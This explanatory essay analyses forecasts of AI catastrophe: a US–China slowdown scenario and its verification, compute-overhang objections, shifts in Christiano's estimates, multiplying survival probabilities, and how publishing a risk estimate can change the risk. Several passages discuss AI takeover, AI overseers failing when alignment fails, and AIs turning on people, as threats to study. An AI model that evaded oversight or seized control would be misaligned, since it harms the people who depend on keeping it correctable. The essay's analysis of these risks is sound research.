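The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is *AI 2040*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published in July 2026. It presents its "Plan A" as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

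Under the agreement 80,000 Hours describes, the two countries would ban rapid intelligence explosions and let AI improve at closer to its historical pace. Companies would publish their research on frontier models, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, but keep their customers' conversations private. Firms in other countries could catch up, so that no single project had an overwhelming lead. Each government would regulate its own companies and be able to check what the others were doing.

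The group thinks a slowdown could feasibly be verified because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

The agreement would also include a way to return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before it, in case it collapsed. Each country would put its new data centres where its rival could destroy them without starting a war, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The rival might also control switches that disable the chips.

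Even with the slowdown, change would not feel slow by ordinary standards. In the scenario, AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and pauses there for as long as alignment remains unsolved. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the document "a wish list".

Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, happens at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He prefers it because he thinks every alternative is worse. Under current conditions, he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people, and his overall view is that "we are not going to solve these problems in time". His overall estimate of catastrophe is therefore above the moderate range of 5–50%.

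### How little an unlikely plan lowers the average

Kokotajlo can give a high overall estimate and still be very confident that slowing down would help. "More likely than not" is not an exact number, so suppose he puts the risk at 60% without Plan A. With the plan it is 15%, a reduction of 45 percentage points. But his overall estimate falls only by 45 points multiplied by the chance that the plan happens.

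| Chance of Plan A | Overall risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | none |
| 5% | 57.8% | 2.2 points |
| 10% | 55.5% | 4.5 points |
| 20% | 51% | 9 points |
| 50% | 37.5% | 22.5 points |

If the chance of Plan A is anywhere in the authors' range of 5–20%, the overall estimate of catastrophe stays above 50%. That chance would have to exceed 22% to bring the estimate into the moderate range. Even a perfectly safe Plan A with a 10% chance of happening would lower the estimate only from 60% to 54%.

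The same arithmetic applies to moderate estimates. A forecaster who puts the risk at 25% without a verified agreement and 10% with one, and who thinks such an agreement is 10% likely, would estimate the overall risk at 23.5%. Ignoring the possibility of an agreement would raise that estimate by only 1.5 points, to 25%.

A weaker measure can lower the average risk as much as a stronger one if it is more likely to happen. Suppose American regulations had a 40% chance of passing and would lower the risk from 60% to 50%. They would lower the average by 4 percentage points, nearly as much as a 10% chance of Plan A. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He has suggested, among other domestic rules, requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research.

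The two published numbers for Plan A cover different things. The 5–20% is for the plan "or something like it", while Kokotajlo's 15% risk is for the plan itself. When the interviewer asked whether people would solve alignment with enough time, he answered "probably", but only "if we do Plan A really well". A hasty agreement with poor inspections might count towards the 5–20% and still carry a risk far above 15%, in which case the reductions in the table are too large. They would also overstate the agreement's effect if the governments most willing to sign it already faced less danger.

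### Thieves and rivals

A developer that slows down gains little if somebody steals its model and continues the work. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. By this account, they reached internal messages on Slack or OpenAI's shared code, and could have extracted most of the companies' work on algorithms. A capable government could presumably steal more.

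Christiano proposes pausing work on training algorithms until security improves, which he thinks would take at least several months and possibly six to twelve. A company that pauses before it has the methods for superintelligence has less for thieves to steal than one that pauses halfway through an intelligence explosion. He accepts that few people share his view.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is nearly the opposite solution to the same problem. Companies would publish their methods, leaving few secrets to steal. That is reasonable while a government agreement controls the large data centres, but without one, publication would help anyone with enough chips to join the race. Christiano's secrecy is suited to companies slowing down on their own.

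Slowing down could also help a rival that doesn't. Kokotajlo answers that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. This argument is most convincing while China is behind. If China caught up, it could keep advancing on its own, and Plan A would help it catch up.

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects China to catch up fully on algorithms and almost fully on computing power under Plan A. If the deal then collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China would be in a much better position to win the race than it is today. Forethought fears that a Chinese victory would probably leave one dictator ruling the world. It still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of AI takeover much more than it would raise the risk of such a dictatorship.

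If those judgements are right, the estimated probability of AI takeover would fall, but the estimate for existential catastrophe would have to include some of the added risk of dictatorship.

### Accumulated computing power

Forethought's main objection is that computing power would keep growing during the slowdown. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that a broken agreement could lead to a faster race than no agreement, and Forethought calculates how much faster. Plan A restricts improvements to algorithms but allows more chips, so the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

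A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so an explosion that began in 2033 would go 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. One that would have taken a year without the plan would take two weeks. By 2040 there would be four steps, so the same explosion would go about 600 times as fast and take less than a day. Anyone who broke the agreement could also start using algorithms that companies had published but regulators had banned.

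The plan relies on the threat to destroy data centres, or "mutually assured compute destruction". Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* mentions this as the plan's answer to the researcher Tom Davidson, who had raised the problem. Forethought doubts that the threat would work, because inspectors would have to detect cheating within days or even hours, and the cheater might copy its model elsewhere before the attack.

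The government that detected the cheating would also have to be willing to act. Under Plan A, China would have to destroy American data centres even though America would then destroy China's. Fear of such retaliation is what holds each side back under nuclear deterrence. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought points out that the chip maker NVIDIA has already lobbied successfully against American export controls. It expects far stronger pressure against destroying an economy.

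One proposed fix is to let highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. Forethought's preferred alternative is to limit chips and let algorithms improve slowly. That would leave less computing power available to a cheater. But it would also mean relying on smaller models whose reasoning is harder to read, and secret projects could obtain better algorithms more easily than data centres. Forethought leans towards limiting chips partly because governments could add more later if they changed their minds, but would find it very hard to destroy chips they already had.

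This objection should worry forecasters more if they think the default path is less dangerous. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 60% with no agreement, 15% if an agreement holds and 80% if it collapses. The agreement lowers the risk as long as its chance of collapsing is below 69%. If a more moderate forecaster puts the three risks at 20%, 5% and 50%, the agreement raises the risk when its chance of collapsing is above 33%. Forethought similarly argues that a faster explosion hardly matters if the ordinary one would almost certainly kill everyone, but matters a great deal if the default risk is 10% and no explosion would otherwise happen. People with moderate estimates have more reason than Kokotajlo to ask how durable an agreement would be.

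A decade-long slowdown would also have to survive several elections and changes of president, and Forethought expects that public support may fade too. Mowshowitz defends the scenario's improbable turns by noting that a future without any unlikely events is even less likely. That is a fair defence of a story, but it doesn't make this particular sequence of events more probable. The scenario's own 5–20% estimate already allows for most of what its critics claim.

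### Signs of coordination in late 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 gave forecasters some evidence about whether anyone will slow down. In September, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described the two companies' agreement on the need to slow as a rare moment, and noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. The companies have the most to lose from slowing alone, so their support is stronger evidence than an outside campaigner's. But they had not committed to a particular pace.

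On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is better evidence of willingness to slow down than a statement would be, because OpenAI gave something up. But it shows less about development than about release, since a company can withhold a model from customers and still use what it has learned. By mid-November OpenAI had launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and EconoTimes reported that the company placed it in the "High" tier for AI self-improvement.

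The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, the day of Christiano's first lecture. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. According to The Next Web, they committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A forecaster might reasonably raise the chance of modest cooperation among some Western companies after the Paris Call, but it is almost no evidence for Plan A, which depends on the American and Chinese governments.

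A pause by a few companies may need less political support. Christiano said on the podcast that a pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, though he didn't say how many of them agree. Two weeks later, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each further step. The agreement would have to include competitors such as Google to remove the pressure to race.

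Even a modest change in the odds of a slowdown could affect a one-year estimate more than most technical news. If the risk is 18% at full speed and 2% with a slowdown, lowering the chance of full speed from 50% to 30% would reduce the average risk from 10% to 6.8%. For a forecaster who puts those risks at 13% and 7%, the same change would reduce the average from 10% to 8.8%.

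## What happens when the three conditions depend on one another?

A forecaster who lowers the chance of full speed from 50% to 30% will usually need to change the other numbers too, because whatever makes a slowdown more likely tends to affect when AGI arrives and how much safety work people do before then. A slowdown delays AGI, which gives researchers more time. An accident that frightened governments would probably bring both a slowdown and more money for safety research.

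Delay lowers a risk estimate that has a deadline, even if nobody uses the extra time. A complete three-year halt would remove nearly all the risk from Christiano's three-year figures, but the danger would return in the fourth year.

Forecasters can also easily count a slowdown twice. Suppose a forecaster has already lowered the chance of AGI by 2030 from 60% to 45% to allow for a 25% chance of a slowdown. If they later multiply by 75% again for the same possible slowdown, they get 34%. If the risk of catastrophe given AGI is 20%, their estimate for 2030 drops from 9% to under 7%, although they have learned nothing new. People can make the same mistake with safety work if they lower the risk from late AGI because researchers will have had longer, then subtract a few more points for the research they expect.

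Accidents cause a different error, because one accident can set off several responses. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a major AI accident before AGI. After an accident, a slowdown and a big increase in safety work are each 60% likely, and without one they are each 10% likely. Overall, each has a 35% chance. A forecaster who judged them separately would multiply the two 65% chances of a response not happening and expect neither response in 42% of futures. The correct figure is 48.5%, because most futures without an accident have neither response. If either response would prevent a catastrophe, and the risk with neither is 40%, the overall risk is about 19%, while separate judgements would give 17%.

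### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate P(doom) by multiplying the chances that different protections fail. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI for the next few thousand years:

- technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make it so;
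- alignment, in which extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity;
- oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to.

Doom here means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people largely free in their own lives, so some of the takeovers Christiano fears would count as survival.

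The table gives the chance of success that five imaginary forecasters assign to each protection, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
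| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

All five totals are correct, but the text around them contains mistakes. The caption to the original table describes multiplying the chances of success, but P(doom) is the product of the chances of failure. Cappelen and colleagues also write that the optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times likelier than the pessimist does. In fact, the pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the optimist's. Their chances of survival are about 34% and 99.99%, so the optimist's is only about three times as high. The paper also reports a P(doom) between 24% and 81% for a sixth forecaster, who gives each protection a 5% to 25% chance of working. The lower end should be 32%.

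The philosophers conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful still needs to be 75% sure that alignment or oversight will succeed to keep the risk down to 5%.

### What the word "given" takes care of

Multiplying these numbers is valid even if the protections depend on one another, because the forecaster estimates each number assuming that the earlier protections have failed. Carlsmith's six premises work the same way. But the forecaster has to apply that assumption properly, which is hard.

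If humanity is equally likely to be in a lucky world, where each protection has a 30% chance of failing, or an unlucky one, where each has a 70% chance, then each protection has a 50% chance of failing overall. All four fail in 0.8% of lucky worlds and 24% of unlucky ones, for an average of 12.4%. This is about twice the moderate optimist's 6.25%, which comes from multiplying four 50% chances. To get 12.4% by multiplying, a forecaster must use 50% for the first protection and then 58%, 64% and 67% for the others, because each failure is more evidence that the world is an unlucky one. A forecaster who uses 50% for all four has probably forgotten to make this adjustment.

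Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that if AI becomes extremely powerful, the best way to oversee it will probably involve other AI, which helps only if that AI is aligned. He supposes that half of the 50% chance of successful oversight depends on aligned AI. The chance of successful oversight is then only 25% if alignment fails, which raises P(doom) from 6.25% to about 9.4%. If instead a third of the 50% depends on aligned AI and another third on a research ban, P(doom) rises to 10.4%.

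Grossi's correction is right for a forecaster who gave oversight a 50% chance without imagining that alignment had failed. A forecaster who did imagine it has already allowed for the loss of AI overseers, so the correction would count that loss twice. Grossi also admits that his equal shares rest on the controversial principle that people who know nothing about several possibilities should treat them as equally likely.

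Another philosopher, Leonard Dung, objects in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the four stories may leave out some ways to survive, which would make P(doom) too high. For example, many powerful AI systems might keep one another in check without human oversight. Calculations like Carlsmith's make P(doom) too low, because they follow only one route to disaster. Dung suggests treating the first method as an upper limit and the second as a lower limit. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept in principle that their estimate is an upper limit, but they doubt that it is much too high.

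The product of the conditional probabilities is an upper limit only if those probabilities are sound. In the example of lucky and unlucky worlds, multiplying four estimates of 50% would give an "upper limit" of 6.25% when the true risk was 12.4%. The two limits must also apply to the same event and period, but Carlsmith's 5% only covers the period to 2070, while the survival stories cover thousands of years.

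### Accidents and failed bans

Because of that long period, a ban saves humanity in this scheme only if it lasts for thousands of years. A ten-year agreement like Plan A therefore counts as a failure of the second protection, "cultural plateau." Any benefit would have to come through better chances for alignment and oversight, and a forecaster who credited the agreement under "cultural plateau" too would count it twice.

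A failed ban could also weaken the later protections. Grossi describes a future in which an accident leads to a ban, funding for AI research dries up, and somebody builds a powerful AI anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself. People would then understand the system less well and have only outdated methods for controlling it. He compares this to nuclear power, where he thinks accidents halted the research that would have produced safer reactors. "The ban failed" also covers futures in which governments never tried one, and the chances for oversight might be quite different there. A forecaster has to estimate how likely each case is and average the chances for oversight across them.

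Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents one of the most plausible routes to a ban. They think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers can't easily claim to have fixed the fault. Even many deaths may not be enough, since countries still allow air pollution, which kills about 7 million people a year, and cars, which kill more than a million.

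Successful safety work can make a slowdown less likely. The philosophers illustrate this with a case they call the Crucial Scenario. In 2030, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop AI development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

Safety work could reduce risk by much less if it also makes a slowdown less likely. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% at full speed and 10% with a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown is 40%. The overall risk is then 22%. If new safety methods cut both risks by a fifth, to 24% and 8%, and the chance of a slowdown stays the same, the overall risk falls to 17.6%. But if the methods also prevent accidents that would have alarmed governments, and the chance of a slowdown drops to 20% as a result, the overall risk falls only to 20.8%,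 a reduction almost three quarters smaller.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say that they propose working hard for a ban after an accident, and that this doesn't support causing an accident. They also don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing an accident spares its victims, and many accidents would never have led to a ban.

The speed of AI progress may also affect the chance of a ban. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that rapid automation could cause enough unrest to make a ban politically possible. Cappelen and colleagues reply that labour unrest has usually delayed technologies instead of stopping them, and that angry workers in the United States have little influence on Chinese policy. Fast automation would also make economies depend on AI sooner, making a ban harder. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure which effect is stronger. Forecasters who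 shorten their timelines therefore can't assume that the chance of a slowdown will stay the same, but they have little evidence for raising or lowering it.

### Seeing a slowdown and causing one

In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues say that anyone choosing a safety strategy may need the probability of doom conditional on that strategy more than the overall probability. But a conditional estimate can still mislead, because it can mean either the risk if we learn that people have slowed AI development or the risk if we make them slow it.

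Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, governments and companies see more worrying behaviour from their models, so the chance of a slowdown is 60%, compared with 20% if it is easy. If alignment is hard, the risk of catastrophe is 60% without a slowdown and 30% with one. If it is easy, the risks are 5% and 2%. The table applies these probabilities to 1,000 possible futures.

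| Alignment | Slowdown? | Futures | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | yes | 300 | 90 |
| Hard | no | 200 | 120 |
| Easy | yes | 100 | 2 |
| Easy | no | 400 | 20 |

A slowdown happens in 400 futures, and 92 of them (23%) end in catastrophe. Of the 600 futures without a slowdown, 140 (also about 23%) end in catastrophe. Someone who compared the two groups would conclude that slowing down is useless, even though it halves the risk when alignment is hard and more than halves it when alignment is easy.

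The groups look equally dangerous because alignment is hard in three quarters of the futures with a slowdown and in only one third of those without. Learning that a slowdown will happen therefore raises the probability that alignment is hard, which in this example almost exactly cancels the slowdown's benefit.

If somebody imposed a slowdown in all 1,000 futures, alignment would still be hard in only half of them, so the risk would be the average of 30% and 2%, or 16%. If somebody prevented a slowdown in all of them, the risk would be the average of 60% and 5%, or 32.5%. Imposing a slowdown rather than preventing one would therefore lower the risk by 16.5 percentage points. The overall estimate is 23.2% when people slow down only if they choose to, so a campaign that made a slowdown certain would lower it by about 7 points.

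A forecaster who ignored the link between difficulty and slowdowns, giving a slowdown the same 40% chance whether alignment was hard or easy, would get an overall estimate of 25.9%. The correct figure is lower because slowdowns are more likely in the cases where they reduce the risk most.

The link could also run the other way. Perhaps alignment is hard mainly when AI improves too fast for governments to react, so a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening if alignment is hard and a 60% chance if it is easy. The risk would then be 9% in futures with a slowdown and about 42% in futures without one. Slowing down would appear to lower the risk by 33 percentage points, but imposing a slowdown would still lower it by only 16.5. The same policy can look worthless or twice as effective as it is, depending on whether slowdowns are more likely when alignment is hard or when it is easy.

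A forecaster can avoid the error by estimating the risk separately for hard and easy alignment, then weighting each estimate by how likely that difficulty seems today, before anyone knows whether a slowdown will happen. This works only if difficulty is the main thing that affects both slowdowns and catastrophes. But trust between governments, for example, might make slowdowns more likely and also lower the risk in other ways. The 16% also depends on an imposed slowdown working as well as a chosen one, which is doubtful if the officials enforcing it have seen nothing to alarm them.

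### The argument about decision markets

Economists and bloggers have argued about the same problem in betting markets. In a 1999 article, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to guide decisions. For example, a company might run two markets on its future share price, one for if it fires its chief executive and one for if it keeps him. The organisers would cancel all bets in the market whose condition wasn't met. If traders expect a higher price in the first market, the board should apparently fire him. Hanson called the use of such markets in government "futarchy".

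The blogger Dynomight (2025), in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that these markets estimate the wrong probability. They estimate P(A|B), the chance of A when we observe B, but a decision about B depends on P(A|do(B)), the chance of A when we bring B about. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all. A trader betting on whether a stranger will die should still pay close attention to the stranger's vitamin D level, because it is evidence of their wealth, weight and smoking habits.

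Dynomight also denies that letting the market make the decision would solve the problem, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay a dollar for heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B. If someone discovers that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the traders will get their money back, so B's price mainly reflects the case where it always lands heads.

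Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, and people did bid the price of B far above that of A. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that such prices are badly biased, but he thinks organisers can avoid the bias in practice. It arises when a decision is based on information that appears after traders have set prices. He suggests letting people with inside knowledge trade, announcing the timing of a decision just before making it, and making some decisions at random.

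In a discussion below the original post, Dynomight asked whether Hanson was claiming that prices converge on the causal probability. The reply was that prices converge on whichever conditional estimate wins bets, and that people should base decisions on that estimate. This does not refute Dynomight's main claim, although Hanson may be right that the practical damage is small when a board decides right after trading closes.

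Hanson's remedies are poorly suited to decisions about slowing AI. Forecasters give their estimates now, but governments will decide later, after accidents or test results nobody has seen yet. The people with the best inside knowledge work for AI companies, which keep much of it secret. No government will announce a single date for the decision or make it at random. Traders who bet on human extinction also could not collect their winnings if they were right.

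The bias can also arise outside markets. A researcher who answers a survey question about the risk "if governments slow AI development" may wonder what made them do it. Christiano's remark that the risk would remain exceptionally high even if governments slowed development sharply can be read this way. If he was imagining governments that had just seen something terrifying, part of the remaining risk comes from whatever they saw, and slowing down would help more than the remark suggests.

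### Christiano in 2023 and 2026

Christiano's estimates show how hard it is to compare two numbers when several conditions have changed together. The table lists the 22% he gave for takeover in April 2023 next to his three-year figures from 2026.

| | April 2023 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 22% | 15% | about 50% |
| Event | takeover by AI that humans build, or by its successors | irreversible loss of control | AI systems "call the shots" and nobody can stop them |
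| Horizon | not stated, but nearly all within ten years of powerful AI | three years | three years |
| Assumed conduct | people do their best to prevent it | whatever he expects people to do | development at full speed |
| Evidence | AI soon after GPT-4's release | AI in the summer of 2026 | the same, and the autumn's results |

Subtracting 22% from 50% suggests that he became 28 points more worried, but using 15% instead of 50% suggests that he became 7 points less worried, which is plainly false. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him in September as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". In November he told Patel that a hypothetical future danger had become a severe one within 6 to 12 months.

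He also gave the same estimate, about 50%, for two different scenarios. In 2023 it was the chance of takeover by human-built systems if nobody tried to avoid it, with no deadline. In 2026 it was the chance of takeover if AI development went at full speed. The 2026 estimate covers only three years, includes the chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive in that time, and allows companies to do a great deal of safety work while they race. Those conditions make takeover less likely, so he must have become much more pessimistic overall to give the same number.

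That could still mean several things. If his 22% is the risk once powerful AI exists, and if in 2023 he saw a 15% chance of it arriving early enough to cause a takeover within three years, his three-year estimate would then have been about 3%. The rise to 15% by September 2026 could come entirely from timelines, if he now thinks arrival in time is 68% likely and the risk given arrival is still 22%. It could just as well come from a 34% chance of arrival and a 44% risk given arrival, which is twice his earlier figure. He hasn't published the numbers needed to tell which explanation is right.

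His evidence doesn't settle it either. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's finding about the pace of progress. Both are mainly reasons to expect powerful AI sooner. But he also told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. They might mature given ten more years, but they probably won't if superintelligence is a year away.

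For this reason, changing only the arrival date is not enough to update his 2023 estimate. That estimate assumed people would make their best efforts. With a decade to prepare, those efforts could include new laws, better security and several generations of alignment research, much of which is impossible in twelve months.

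## Can publishing a risk estimate change the risk?

Published estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe influence how likely people think one is, which partly determines how hard they try to prevent it. If Christiano's warnings persuade governments to slow AI development, the risk will end up lower than his estimate. If the warnings instead convince a government that it must have the technology first, the risk may end up higher. Forecasts that affect what they predict are called reflexive, and economists debated them long before there were any about AI.

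### Forecasts that stay true after publication

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Performative Prediction* (2023), his reasoning was that people act on any forecast with enough authority and reach, and their actions change the outcome, which can't happen when an astronomer predicts an eclipse.

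Two papers from 1954 answered him by examining whether a forecaster could publish a number that would still be correct after everyone had reacted to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied market prices. Herbert Simon studied election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog.

They proved that such a number exists if people's reactions are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Suppose a pollster can publish any vote share from 0% to 100%. A forecast of 0% cannot be too high, and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low. If the pollster imagines raising the forecast gradually from 0% to 100%, the outcome also changes gradually, so at some point the forecast must go from too low to too high. The forecast is exactly right at that point, which mathematicians call a fixed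 point.

The pollster can't locate the point from the proof alone. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that in the 1954 model forecasters must know exactly how people will react, including how far people will believe them, so they might never find the correct number. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a more general model of an economy under uncertainty. In that model, a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

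### A worked example

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 50% if nobody tries to prevent it and 10% if people do everything they can. On a scale of effort from 0 to 1, the risk is 50% minus 40 percentage points times effort. Suppose also that people set their effort at twice the probability that a famous researcher publishes, up to the maximum of 1.

| Published estimate | Effort | Actual risk |
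|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 42% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 34% |
| 27.8% | 0.56 | 27.8% |
| 40% | 0.8 | 18% |
| 50% | 1 | 10% |

In a simple example, the risk after publication is 0.5 − 0.8p, where p is the published estimate. Publishing 50% would frighten people into cutting the risk to 10%, while publishing 10% would reassure them and leave it at 42%. The estimate equals the resulting risk when p = 0.5 − 0.8p, so p = 0.5 ÷ 1.8, or about 28%.

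If people were less trusting and made only half as much effort in response to the same estimate, the published estimate that matched the resulting risk would be about 36%. Two researchers who agree completely about AI could therefore need to publish different numbers because the public believes one of them more.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning, where a model's predictions often affect the people they are about. A bank that predicts a borrower will default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. A bank using such a model would have no reason to change it after seeing the results. The 28% forecast is stable in this sense.

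Companies usually look for such a model by repeatedly retraining on new data. A forecaster in the example could do the same by publishing whatever the risk had just become, giving 50%, 10%, 42%, 16%, 37% and so on, gradually settling near 28%. The swings shrink because each extra percentage point in the estimate lowers the risk by only 0.8 points. If effort were three times the published probability, the forecaster would eventually alternate between 10% and 38% forever, even though an estimate of about 23% would prove accurate. An AI catastrophe can happen at most once, so a real forecaster can't find the right estimate by trial and error and has to predict how people will react.

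Sometimes no published estimate can be correct. Suppose governments do nothing unless the published risk exceeds 20%, and then do everything possible. Publishing any estimate up to 20% leads to a risk of 50%, and publishing any higher estimate leads to a risk of 10%. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which repeated retraining makes the predictions jump between 0 and 1. The continuity condition rules out such cases, but real policies often have thresholds.

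Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster can get around thresholds by choosing the forecast partly at random. In the example, a forecaster could publish 20% a quarter of the time and slightly above 20% the rest of the time. The risk would then be 50% in the first case and 10% in the second, which averages 20%, as forecast. This may suit a school that predicts which of its thousands of pupils need help, but it is of little use to a researcher making one forecast about one world, who will be wrong by either 30 or 10 percentage points.

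### Why the accurate forecast may not be the safest

In the first example, publishing the only accurate estimate leaves a 28% risk of catastrophe, while publishing a badly inaccurate estimate of 50% leaves a 10% risk. A researcher who cared only about preventing catastrophe would therefore publish the inaccurate estimate. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) makes the general point that choosing a rule purely for accuracy ignores how good the outcomes are.

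The exaggeration could backfire if people noticed it and stopped believing the researcher. But 50% is also the true risk without any effort, so the researcher could publish "50% if nobody acts", much as climate scientists publish scenarios. This would be true, and it could prompt the same effort, provided readers reacted to the number and ignored the condition. Readers who expected other people to act might relax instead.

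Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. Forecasting contests often use a quadratic score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If forecasts can't affect events, people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this is usually not true when forecasts do affect events.

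The example above shows why. A researcher who honestly publishes 28% has an expected score of about 0.201. Publishing 35% improves the score to about 0.188, even though the researcher knows the risk will then be only 22%. The extra alarm makes catastrophe rarer and so easier to forecast, which improves the score by more than the 13-point error worsens it. In simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors of more than 5–10% were common. They also designed scoring rules for yes-or-no questions that make the best-scoring answer arbitrarily close to an honest one, if the forecaster's influence is limited. No such rule works for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

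Several forecasts may also be equally accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that predicts how likely customers are to rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Because readers act on the prediction, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove accurate if published. The bank's customers would prefer 10%, but an editor who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to choose it over 90%.

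### How alarm could raise the risk

The forecast in the 28% example is self-defeating because it makes the predicted event less likely. The bank run is self-fulfilling because fear of it helps cause it. An alarming estimate of AI risk could also be self-fulfilling if it speeds up AI development more than it improves safety.

Suppose the risk is 20% if nobody publishes an estimate, and each percentage point in a published estimate adds 0.6 points to the risk. Publishing 20% raises the risk to 32%, and publishing 32% instead raises it to about 39%. Only an estimate of 50% matches the risk that results from publishing it. A researcher who published 50% would be accurate, but would have raised the risk by 30 points.

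Publishing a risk estimate could change the risk by advertising AI's power to investors and generals, who may pay more attention to the power than to the danger. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who has warned about AI for decades, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and Yudkowsky influenced people mainly through his arguments, not a published percentage. But Altman was there when OpenAI began, so his account carries some weight.

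Fear of AI can also speed up the race to build it. People who think AGI is both dangerous and inevitable may want the most careful developer to build it first, and may join or fund that developer, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry. A very high estimate could instead make people fatalistic, since working on a problem seems pointless if it is almost certain to kill everyone. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about AI raised people's sense of the risk the most, but hopeful messages did more to increase support for regulation, partly by making regulation seem more likely to work. Fearful messages had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause, so fear doesn't simply discourage people from acting.

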